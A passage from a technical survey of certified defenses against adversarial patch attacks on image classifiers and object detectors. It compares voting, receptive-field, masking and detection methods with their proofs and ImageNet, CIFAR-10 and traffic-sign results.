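Larger pictures are much harder to certify with interval bounds. A 42 × 42 patch has 33,489 possible locations in a 224 × 224 picture, and at each one, 1,764 pixels can take any value. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Five years later, in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) still described interval bounds as limited to low-resolution pictures.

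### Voting on bands of columns

Levine and Feizi's method, structured ablation, does not require bounding what happens inside the network. Later papers usually call it derandomized smoothing. A classifier labels a picture many times, each time seeing only a narrow band of columns, with a "no information" marker replacing everything else. A band starts at each column, and bands that reach the right edge continue at the left, so a picture 32 pixels wide gets 32 votes. The label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

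A patch can influence only the bands that touch it. Suppose the bands are four columns wide and a 5 × 5 patch covers columns 10 to 14. The first band to touch it starts at column 7 and the last at column 14, so the patch touches eight bands. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s, wherever the patch is.

Let n_c be the number of votes for label c. The theorem states that c remains the prediction under every m × m patch if, for every other label c′,

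n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1) + t.

The margin includes a factor of 2 because one changed vote can both remove a vote from c and add one to c′. The last term, t, accounts for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. It is 1 if c has the higher number and 0 otherwise.

On CIFAR-10, with m = 5 and s = 4, the attacker controls 8 of the 32 votes, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees that the prediction won't change. If 25 bands vote "cat" and 7 vote "dog", the worst patch changes the count to 17 against 15, and "cat" still wins. If the vote is 24 against 8, the worst patch produces a tie.

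The proof is based on vote counts and requires no assumptions about the classifier, so engineers can use a network of any size or design. This was not practical with interval bounds.

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. Of the h × w possible s × s blocks, (m + s − 1)² touch the patch. In the earlier example of a 3 × 3 patch on an 8 × 8 picture, 16 of the 64 possible 2 × 2 blocks touch the patch, which gives the probability of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a 12 × 12 block is as likely to touch a 5 × 5 patch as a band of four columns is, and it contains slightly more pixels (144 instead of 128). But columns gave somewhat better certified accuracy in the tests, and they require 32 passes through the network instead of 1,024.

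With so few possible bands, the classifier can label all of them, so the vote count is exact and the certificate holds with certainty. Counting every band also raised certified accuracy in a validation test on CIFAR-10, from 50.4% with vote shares estimated from random samples to 57.4%.

Levine and Feizi also let the classifier abstain on a band, or vote for several labels if the band gave good evidence for each. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many bands of a handwritten digit are completely black. The change made little difference on CIFAR-10, where no band is blank.

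On the CIFAR-10 test set, structured ablation reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% against 5 × 5 patches, almost twice the 30.3% from interval bounds. Its clean accuracy was 83.8%, and training took 2.5 GPU-hours. Interval bounds did better on MNIST, with 60.4% compared with 52.4% for structured ablation.

Structured ablation also worked on ImageNet, but poorly. On 1,000 test pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, with bands 25 columns wide, certified accuracy against 42 × 42 patches was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. A patch of that size touches 66 of the 299 bands, so certifying a prediction requires the winning label to lead by 132 votes, and each vote is based on only a twelfth of the picture.

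The 13.9% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while the nearly identical 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing retained under the adaptive attack is an upper bound.

### Networks with small receptive fields

Structured ablation is slow because it runs the network once for every band. An alternative is a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, called the feature's receptive field, so that one pass produces all the votes.

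Each receptive field in ResNet-50, a standard classifier, measures 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole picture. A patch anywhere can therefore affect most of the features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture, and it mislabeled 99.9% of the pictures. The share of individual features that would give the wrong label on their own rose by only 24.5 percentage points, from 59.9% to 84.4%. A few features with extremely large values were enough to dominate the sum.

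BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with small receptive fields. It replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters, which combine neighboring positions, with 1 × 1 filters, which do not. If the receptive fields are r pixels wide and their centers are d pixels apart, a patch of width p can affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉

features in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the same count as for bands. A BagNet with 17-pixel receptive fields spaced 8 pixels apart has 26 × 26 features, and a 32 × 32 patch can affect at most 6 × 6 of them, or about 5%.

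Those few features could still dominate the sum, so a defense also has to limit how much each one contributes. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) squeezes every feature's score for every label into the range from −1 to 1. At worst, a corrupted feature then gives −1 to the correct label and 1 to a wrong one. If a patch reaches k features, together they can give a wrong label at most 2k more than the correct one, so the prediction is safe if the other features give the correct label a lead of more than 2k over every other label.

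PatchGuard removes the region where large scores appear instead of changing the scores themselves. For each label, it finds the window of features with the most evidence for that label and deletes that window before adding up the rest. The window is as large as the area a patch can corrupt. For a wrong label, PatchGuard deletes either the attacked window or another window with at least as much evidence, so the label's total cannot exceed the evidence outside the attacked window.

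Suppose a row of six features each gives 3 points to "stop sign" and 1 point to "yield", and a patch can corrupt two neighboring features. "Yield" can end up with at most 4 points, from the four features that the patch does not reach. "Stop sign" loses the 6 points in the attacked window and may lose another 6 when the defense deletes features, but it keeps at least 6, so the prediction is safe. Without the deletion, the attacker could give "yield" a thousand points through a single feature.

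Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, PatchGuard had a certified accuracy of 26.0%, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the deletion step and partly to having trained their network with the certificate in mind. PatchGuard is also fast, taking 16.6 milliseconds per picture on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 11.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 387.9 for structured ablation.

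Larger receptive fields make each feature more informative, but they also let a patch affect more features. On ImageNette, enlarging the fields from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%.

PatchGuard's guarantee depends on the size of its window, and it certifies nothing against patches larger than the window allows for. A voting certificate has no such cutoff, because the same votes certify a picture against any patch that can't change enough of them to overturn the winning class's lead. PatchGuard's users can choose a larger window with little loss of certified accuracy. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 86.0% of pictures against 1% patches with a window sized for 4.5% patches, compared with 89.0% with a window sized for 1% patches.

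#### Counting the votes at each location

Requiring a lead of 2(m + s − 1) is conservative, because it assumes that every vote the patch reaches was originally for the correct label. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, instead checked each patch location separately, using the votes actually cast there.

Suppose 23 of the 32 CIFAR-10 bands vote "cat" and 9 vote "dog". The lead of 14 is too small for the general rule. But if any eight neighboring bands include at least two "dog" votes, a patch can change at most six "cat" votes to "dog". That leaves 17 votes for "cat" and 15 for "dog", so the prediction is safe.

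Their defense, BagCert, applies this rule to a BagNet-like network that turns each feature's score for each label into a vote of 0 or 1. The rule uses only the votes from a single pass, so it adds no noticeable time. On the same models, it gave higher certified accuracy than the general rule, by about three points on CIFAR-10 and by four points on ImageNet (22.9% versus 18.9%). The best CIFAR-10 model reached 60% certified accuracy and 86% clean accuracy. Running certification on all 10,000 test pictures took 43 seconds with this model, compared with 788 for structured ablation with blocks.

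Metzen and Yatsura also found that column bands are very weak against wide, short patches. An attacker has no reason to prefer square patches, and a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high covers about as many pixels as a 5 × 5 square. But with bands of four columns, it can change 27 of the 32 votes, so no lead is large enough to certify the prediction. Patches of 24 × 1 and 12 × 2 pixels reduced the certified accuracy of column bands almost to zero, while BagCert stayed at 40% or more for every shape of that area. Metzen and Yatsura therefore do not regard column bands as a general defense against patches.

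### Vision transformers as voters

Structured ablation can only be as accurate as the classifier that labels the bands. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 combine information from neighboring pixels layer by layer, so most of their computation goes to the blank area around the band. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information from all the tokens in every layer, so it can leave out the tokens for blank squares.

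Salman, Jain and colleagues, in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022), kept the voting rule of structured ablation and changed only the classifier. With bands of 19 columns on 224 × 224 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 18.3% against 2% patches and a clean accuracy of 51.5%. ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, reached 31.6% certified and 63.5% clean accuracy, and the larger ViT-B reached 38.3% and 69.3%. The comparison isolates the effect of the transformer fairly well, since the team trained the ResNet themselves and got better results from it than Levine and Feizi had.

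Wider bands improved accuracy on unaltered pictures with almost no loss of certified accuracy. When Salman and colleagues used bands 37 columns wide at test time, ViT-B's clean accuracy rose to 73.2% and its certified accuracy stayed at 38.2%. Without the defense, clean accuracy is 81.8% for ViT-B and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

Leaving out the empty tokens also saved time. Labeling 1,024 pictures took 149.5 seconds when ResNet-50 classified the bands and 31.5 seconds when ViT-B did, although ViT-B is a much larger network. Starting a band at every tenth column instead of every column cut the ViT-B time to 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 takes. Certified accuracy fell slightly, to 36.9%. It was also 36.9% against 1% patches, probably because with so few bands the smaller patch can overlap as many of them as the larger one.

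### Comparison at equal patch size

The table below compares these defenses against square patches. The ImageNet patches cover 2% of the picture, which is 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture or 42 × 42 in a 299 × 299 one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ViP and VOT, two later voting defenses.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 patch: clean | Certified | ImageNet, 2% patch: clean | Certified |
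|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8% | 30.3% | – | – |
| Structured ablation, original | 83.8% | 57.6% | 44.6% | 13.9% |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% | 9.3% | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9% | 47.3% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchGuard with column bands | 84.6% | 57.7% | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| BagCert | 86% | 60% | 45.3% | 22.9% |
| Structured ablation with ViT-B | – | – | 69.3% | 38.3% |
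| ViP | – | – | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| VOT | – | – | 71.4% | 41.2% |

Salman and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of 67.6% for ViT-B on CIFAR-10. The table omits this result because the figures they list for earlier methods match PatchGuard's results for 5 × 5 patches, although they give the patch size as 4 × 4.

The ranking would change if the attacker used a long, thin strip. Against bands of 19 columns, a strip 94 pixels wide, even if only one pixel high, can affect 112 of the 224 votes in an ImageNet picture, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the prediction. The 38.3% figure for ViT-B therefore does not apply to a strip of tape across a sign.

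Later work has built on the version of structured ablation that uses a transformer, but has raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by only about three points. Double masking, which hides parts of the image instead of restricting each vote to a small part, does better. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that it has a certified accuracy of 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image and a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

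### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

Unlike the earlier masking defenses, voting can certify a picture after an attacker has changed its label. As with norm certificates, the certificate also covers the original picture if the attacker stayed within the threat model, here at most one patch of the assumed size.

Certifying a patched picture requires a larger original lead, because the patch may already have reduced it. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch can reduce the lead by 16, and the remaining lead must still be at least 16. Ignoring ties, the original vote must therefore be unanimous to guarantee that every patched version of the picture also receives a certificate.

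Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often ImageNet pictures meet the stricter condition. Against 32 × 32 patches, VOT certified 41.2% of clean pictures but could guarantee a certificate for every patched version of only 12.1%. Against 16 × 16 patches, the figures were 50.9% and 30.5%. A system that acts only on certified labels would therefore lose most of its certified coverage if attackers could place the larger patches.

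### Certifying the first few labels

Some applications, such as a shopping app that suggests products from a photograph, show the user several likely labels. They need a guarantee that the correct label stays among the top k. PatchGuard can provide this guarantee, but it compares the correct label with each rival separately, as if the attacker could give all the votes it controls to every rival at once.

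In an example from Zhou and colleagues (2025), "panda" has 9 votes, and "cat" and "dog" have 4 each. A patch that controls three of the "panda" votes leaves "panda" with 6 and can raise either "cat" or "dog" to 7. It cannot raise both even to 6, which would take four votes, so "panda" stays in the top two. If we compared "panda" with each rival separately, we would count both as overtaking it and put it in third place.

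The defense CostCert calculates the smallest number of votes an attacker would need to push the correct label out of the top k, and compares it with the number the attacker controls. Against 96 × 96 patches on ImageNet, which cover 18% of the picture, its certified accuracy was up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard's was zero. These percentages are for a weaker guarantee than the ones in the table, because the correct label only has to be among the top k.

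### More than one patch

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticizes structured ablation for reducing clean accuracy, slowing the classifier down, and relying on assumptions about the size and placement of patches. Its example is medical images, where artifacts can be irregular or spread over several regions. But the theorem holds for a single patch at any location, so the objection about placement applies only to several patches.

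Two separate patches can touch twice as many bands as one. With bands of 19 columns on a 224 × 224 picture, two 32 × 32 patches can control 100 of the 224 votes, so the winning label needs a lead of about 200 votes. Two 48 × 48 patches can control 132 votes, more than half, so certification is impossible. This agrees with the tests by Zhou and colleagues in 2026, in which VOT certified no pictures against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

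## Patch certificates from masking

Voting defenses lose accuracy because each vote uses only a small part of the image. Masking instead hides one region at a time, large enough to contain a patch, and lets the classifier use everything else. If a mask covers the patch completely, the classifier gives that masked image the same label it would have without the attack, but the defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch.

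*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies predictions against adversarial patches with double masking. It covers parts of the picture with one mask and then two, and compares the predictions. The method works with any image classifier, and most later masking defenses build on it.

### Covering every possible patch

A 32 × 32 patch fits into a 224 × 224 picture in 37,249 positions, which is too many to mask one by one. Masks somewhat larger than the patch can cover all these positions in far fewer steps. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighboring masks start s pixels apart, a mask width of

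m = p + s − 1

is enough. The first mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1. A patch that sticks out on the right ends at pixel m or later, so it starts at pixel m − p + 1 = s or later, and the second mask starts at s. If the patch sticks out of the second mask too, the same argument applies to the third.

In a row of six pixels, a two-pixel mask needs five positions to guarantee that one of them fully covers a two-pixel patch. Widening the mask to three pixels reduces this to three positions, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3.

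PatchCleanser normally uses six mask positions in each direction, for a total of 36 masks. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, its formula gives masks of 64 × 64 pixels, spaced 33 pixels apart. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch.

### Two rounds of masks

To label a picture, PatchCleanser goes through up to three steps:

1. It classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
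2. Otherwise it finds the most common label and looks at every mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and classifies the picture again. If all these two-mask predictions agree with the label from the first mask, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this check, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it "cat". In the first round, 34 masks leave enough of the patch visible to give "cat". One covers the whole patch and gives "dog", and another covers part of it and gives "fox". In the second round, the label stays "dog" wherever a second mask is added to the "dog" mask, because the patch is already covered. Adding the "dog" mask to the "fox" mask changes the label from "fox" to "dog", so the algorithm rejects "fox". It returns "dog",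 although 34 of the 36 first-round masks gave "cat".

### The proof

A clean picture passes the certification test if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs of identical masks, which amount to a single mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that if a picture passes, double masking returns the correct label for every patched version of it.

Let the correct label be "dog", and let M be a mask that covers the patch. A masked version of the patched picture that includes M contains none of the attacker's pixels. It is identical to the same masked version of the clean picture, so the classifier labels it "dog". This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

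- In the first round, M gives "dog", so the 36 masks cannot all agree on a wrong label.
- In the second round, a wrong label from any first mask fails the check, because one of the second masks is M and that pair gives "dog".
- The algorithm can end with a wrong majority label only if no mask passes the second round. But if the majority label is wrong, M is one of the masks that disagree with it. With M in place every second mask gives "dog", so the algorithm returns "dog" before it reaches the last step.

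The proof applies to any classifier and any patch colors. However, it requires a mask that covers the whole patch, so the defender has to choose a maximum patch size in advance.

### Cost and results on ImageNet

The order of two masks makes no difference, so 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 different pairs. A certificate requires correct predictions for all 630 pairs and all 36 single masks, or 666 predictions in total. Labeling a picture usually takes far fewer, because the 36 one-mask predictions for an unattacked picture tend to agree, and each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds at most 35 new predictions.

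Xiang and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on ImageNet. The clean accuracies with the defense are for the masks that cover 2% patches.

| Classifier | Accuracy without defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
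| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

The defense reduces clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the transformer reached 89.1% certified accuracy against patches covering the same share of the picture as a 5 × 5 patch on the original, compared with 60% for BagCert. Certified accuracy falls slowly as patches grow. On ImageNet, it was 46.1% against 64 × 64 patches and 20.5% against patches covering a quarter of the picture.

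Masks can also have other shapes, which matters because long strips defeat voting on columns. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, including a strip one pixel high across its full width. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone. For two patches, each single mask becomes a pair of masks, so the test has to try four masks at a time. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

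The main drawback is speed. With 36 masks, the transformer took 672 milliseconds per picture. Using fewer and larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3% because larger masks hide more of the object. Clean accuracy was still 82.7%.

### Recovering the label or detecting the attack

PatchCleanser offers certified recovery, which means the defense returns the correct label under any patch in the threat model. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee, under which a patch may cause a wrong label but the defense always gives a warning when it does.

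Detection needs only one round of masks. The defense classifies the picture without a mask and under each mask, and gives a warning if any labels differ. If a clean picture gets the correct label under every mask, no patch can cause an undetected error. When a patch causes a wrong label on the unmasked picture, the mask that covers the patch still gives the correct label, and the mismatch triggers the warning.

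This one-mask test requires 36 correct predictions instead of 666, so more pictures pass it. When Xiang and colleagues ran both kinds of defense with the same masks on ImageNet, detection reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% against patches covering 2% of the picture. But an attacker can force a warning on every picture, so detection's higher percentage does not make it the better defense. A driver can take over after a warning, but a driverless vehicle still needs a label.

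### Splitting the network to save time

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *PATCHCURE* that many certified patch defenses need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every mask. Defenses with small receptive fields, such as PatchGuard, run the network once but are much less accurate.

PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with double masking by splitting the network. The early layers have small receptive fields and run only once, producing a grid of features. Double masking then hides blocks of features instead of blocks of pixels, and only the remaining layers run again for each mask. If each feature depends on a square 32 pixels wide and the squares are 16 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can affect at most four features in each direction. A mask that covers those features removes all of the patch's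 influence, so the double-masking proof still applies.

The designer chooses where to split the network. An early split leaves more layers to run for each mask, which takes longer but usually gives higher clean and certified accuracy. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser. A late split leaves only a simple final step to run for each mask. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended vision transformer, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet is more than 18 percentage points above that of earlier fast defenses.

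### A single round of masks and the best certified accuracy

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, try to avoid the second round altogether. They place the masks so that at least k of them cover every possible patch. A mask of width M covers a patch of width p if the patch's center falls within a window of width M − p inside the mask. In a square picture of width L, covering every location k times therefore takes at least about

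k L² / (M − p)²

masks. CertMask classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that one, and otherwise it returns the most common label.

With a vision transformer, k = 6 and 48 × 48 masks, CertMask has a reported certified accuracy of 75.5% against 2% patches on ImageNet, 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, and a clean accuracy of 84.5%. The number of predictions grows linearly with the number of masks rather than quadratically, but CertMask uses many more masks. For this setting the formula gives 1,176 predictions, compared with at most 666 for PatchCleanser.

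The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose a picture of a dog gets the correct label under each single mask, and six masks fully cover the attacker's patch. If a seventh mask hides most of the patch, the classifier may label that version "dog" too, giving "dog" seven votes. If every other version gets the label "cat", no label has exactly six votes, so the majority rule returns "cat".

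The effect of k raises the same doubt. Against 3% patches, certified accuracy was highest, at 78.6%, when only one mask had to cover each patch. One correct vote cannot identify the right label when the attacker can influence many others. The results are also close to the 74.3% that the one-mask test reaches, so they probably show how often CertMask could guarantee detection.

CertMask's 75.5% is the highest certified accuracy reported for recovery against 2% patches on ImageNet, but the published proof does not support it. The best result that the double-masking proof supports is 64.9%, with a clean accuracy of 82.4%. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) achieved it by changing how they trained the classifier and leaving the defense itself unchanged, as Lyu and colleagues report in their comparison. PatchCleanser's classifiers were trained with Cutout, on pictures with squares blanked out at random.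 Saha and colleagues replaced this with Greedy Cutout, another form of training on masked pictures.

### Traffic signs

Training makes a much larger difference when a small detail determines the label. A dog is usually still recognizable when a mask covers part of it, but a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the number.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (November 2026) applied PatchCleanser to the German traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes. The researchers used a random 2,000 of its 12,630 test pictures and patches that covered 2.4% of the picture. They trained a small five-layer network on 32 × 32 pictures and adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to 128 × 128 pictures. The patches were 5 × 5 pixels for the small network and 20 × 20 for the ResNet-50, and the 36 masks were 9 × 9 and 38 × 38, respectively.

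After normal training, both networks labeled at least 97.9% of the unaltered signs correctly without the defense. But PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the pictures with the small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. For the small network, a single mask near the edge caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same without their digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit pictures received a certificate.

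The researchers then trained both networks on pictures of signs, each covered with two masks from the defense's own set. They chose the first mask from the central 16 at least half the time. The networks had to learn to use whatever remained visible. Since the defense and the certification test stayed the same, the proof still applied.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defense | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defense | Accuracy under attack, with defense |
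|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked signs | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defense made both networks slightly less accurate under attack, because the masks caused more errors than they prevented. With masked training, it made them more accurate under attack, and their clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 points.

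The baseline is weaker than PatchCleanser as its designers used it, because its networks were trained without covered pictures. Ordinary Cutout training might have produced part of the gain. The accuracies under attack are also optimistic, because the attacker optimized each patch against the undefended network, at one random location, without accounting for the masks. The certified accuracies don't depend on the attack, but they come from one training run per setting. All the patches were digital, so the experiment did not test printed stickers on real signs.

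### Raising more warnings to certify more pictures

The one-mask test for detection cannot certify a picture if even one mask leads to a wrong label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels correctly, but that some masks change to "100 km/h". An attacker can place a patch where one of those masks would cover it and make the classifier return "100 km/h" for the unmasked picture and under every other mask. All the labels then agree, so the defense gives no warning.

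Failing this test is a sign of danger, unlike a missing norm certificate. Zhou and colleagues used 32 × 32 patches to cause undetected errors in almost all the ImageNet pictures that had failed it. For traffic signs that had failed, the share was more than a quarter.

The HiCert defense also looks at confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its label. It warns if any masked label differs from the label for the whole picture or has a confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean picture if every wrong one-mask label has a confidence below τ.

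The proof again starts from the mask that covers the patch, because the attacker cannot affect the prediction under that mask. If that prediction is correct, it differs from the attacker's wrong label and causes a warning. If it is wrong, its confidence is below τ, which also causes a warning.

With τ = 0, HiCert is the same as the one-mask test. Zhou and colleagues compared several thresholds on ImageNet, with 32 × 32 patches and a classifier that had a clean accuracy of 82.5%:

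| Threshold τ | Certified accuracy (detection) | Correctly labeled clean pictures that cause a warning | Accuracy on clean pictures without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-mask test) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 94.3% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 96.6% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 98.6% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every picture that the classifier labels correctly, but it falsely warns on nearly half of them. At τ = 1 it would warn on every picture, making the guarantee trivial. Certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the rate of false warnings. The share of clean pictures that were correctly labeled, certified and free of warnings fell from 69.3% with the one-mask test to 42.4% at τ = 0.8.

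Some of HiCert's extra warnings are for clean pictures that the classifier got wrong. The one-mask test passed 37.9% of all misclassified clean pictures without a warning, while HiCert at τ = 0.8 passed 6.1%. On German traffic signs, HiCert raised certified accuracy from 74.3% to 91.7% at the same threshold. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 60.0% for ResNet-50, which is for recovery and comes from a different classifier.

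### Recovering the label without a warning

Combining recovery with detection is difficult because both depend on disagreement between the labels predicted under different masks. PatchCleanser starts its second round only when the first-round labels disagree, and a detection defense gives a warning in exactly that situation. A system that ran both would give a warning nearly every time PatchCleanser recovered the correct label from an attacked image.

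*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares the labels from two recovery defenses, double masking and voting on small parts of the picture. It returns the label from double masking and gives a warning if voting gives a different label.

If both defenses certify the same label for a clean picture, they also return that label for every patched version. CrossCert is then guaranteed to return the right label without a warning, which Zhou and colleagues call an "unwavering" certificate. If both defenses give the clean picture the same label but only one can certify it, CrossCert can still guarantee detection, because the certified defense keeps the right label and a wrong label from the other causes a disagreement.

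CrossCert also gives a warning when double masking falls back on the majority label. The original algorithm can do this even for a certified picture. If most first-round labels are correct, the mask that covers the patch agrees with the majority, so the algorithm never checks it in the second round. CrossCert checks every first mask in the second round, so a certified picture never reaches the majority-label fallback.

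Against 2% patches on ImageNet, CrossCert gave 39.5% of pictures an unwavering certificate. It guaranteed detection for 63.2%, compared with 74.0% for ViP, a defense that uses the one-mask test. The voting defense limits the unwavering share because it can certify only 41.2% of pictures by itself. CrossCert takes its labels from double masking, which gives it a clean accuracy of 81.8%.

### Certificates for pictures that may already contain a patch

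PatchCleanser's certification test needs a clean picture and its correct label. A deployed system can't run the test, because the camera's picture may already contain a patch and nobody has labeled it. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify only labeled test pictures.

In place of the correct label, the system could use its own prediction for the whole picture and check whether every two-mask prediction agrees with it. This check always fails on a certifiable picture that has been attacked successfully, because the prediction for the whole picture is wrong, while masking the patch restores the correct label. Double masking still recovers the correct label, but the system has no certificate for it.

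In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented MRCert, the first masking defense that can certify pictures that already contain a patch. Such a certificate has to cover every version of the picture with one further patch, and some of those versions differ from the original in two places. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks at a time and treats apparently clean and apparently patched pictures differently.

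MRCert returns the label predicted for the unmasked image if all two-mask predictions agree with it, and certifies that label if all three-mask predictions also agree. If any two-mask prediction disagrees, MRCert searches for a mask whose predicted label stays the same when any two further masks are added. It returns that label, and certifies it if it also stays the same when any three further masks are added.

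If a clean picture keeps its correct label under every combination of four masks, MRCert guarantees the correct label and a certificate for the picture and all its patched versions. Masking the patch leaves only pixels from the clean picture, so adding three more masks produces one of these four-mask combinations. Zhou and colleagues measured how many ImageNet pictures meet this condition and compared MRCert with PatchCURE and the voting defense VOT.

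| Defense | Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified, clean picture | Certificate guaranteed for every patched version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 × 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 × 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 × 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 × 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 × 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

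MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking and certifies somewhat more patched pictures than voting. But against 32 × 32 patches, it can guarantee a certificate under attack for fewer than one picture in six, because four masks often hide too much of the picture.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with real patches. Of the pictures that the unprotected classifier mislabeled, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% with patches of 16 × 16 pixels and 24.8% with patches of 32 × 32. PatchCURE often recovered the correct label but could not certify any of these pictures.

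## Patch certificates for object detectors and other models with many outputs

Voting and masking certify one label per picture. Cars and surveillance cameras mostly use object detectors, which return a list of boxes. A patch may remove some objects from the list and leave others, so a certifier has to examine each object separately.

### Certified recall

A detector's recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and its precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Certified recall is the share of objects that the detector provably still finds, whatever the patch shows and wherever the threat model lets the attacker put it. Whether an object counts as found depends on a rule for how much a box must overlap it.

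Tests without an attacker usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the detected box shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together. A box is correct if it has the right label and its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Certificates for detectors mostly use intersection over area (IoA):

IoA = (area shared by the two boxes) / (area of the true box) > T.

Suppose a person fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels in a 416 × 416 picture. A "person" box around the upper half of the body has an IoU and an IoA of 0.5. A "person" box around the entire picture has an IoU of only 0.12, but an IoA of 1. The IoA rule therefore guarantees that the detector reports the person, but guarantees little about the person's location. At T = 0, the usual setting, any overlap counts as a detection.

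Verifiers for pixel norms use a similar rule. In the detector benchmark of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a picture passes if at least one box still reports the same object, with enough confidence, under every bounded change to the pixels. The network is a much smaller version of YOLOv2. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it takes 52 × 52 pixel pictures and returns 845 boxes.

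### DetectorGuard: a box or a warning

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first certified defense against patches that hide objects from a detector. It runs an ordinary detector next to a classifier with small receptive fields and warns if the classifier finds an object that the detector missed.

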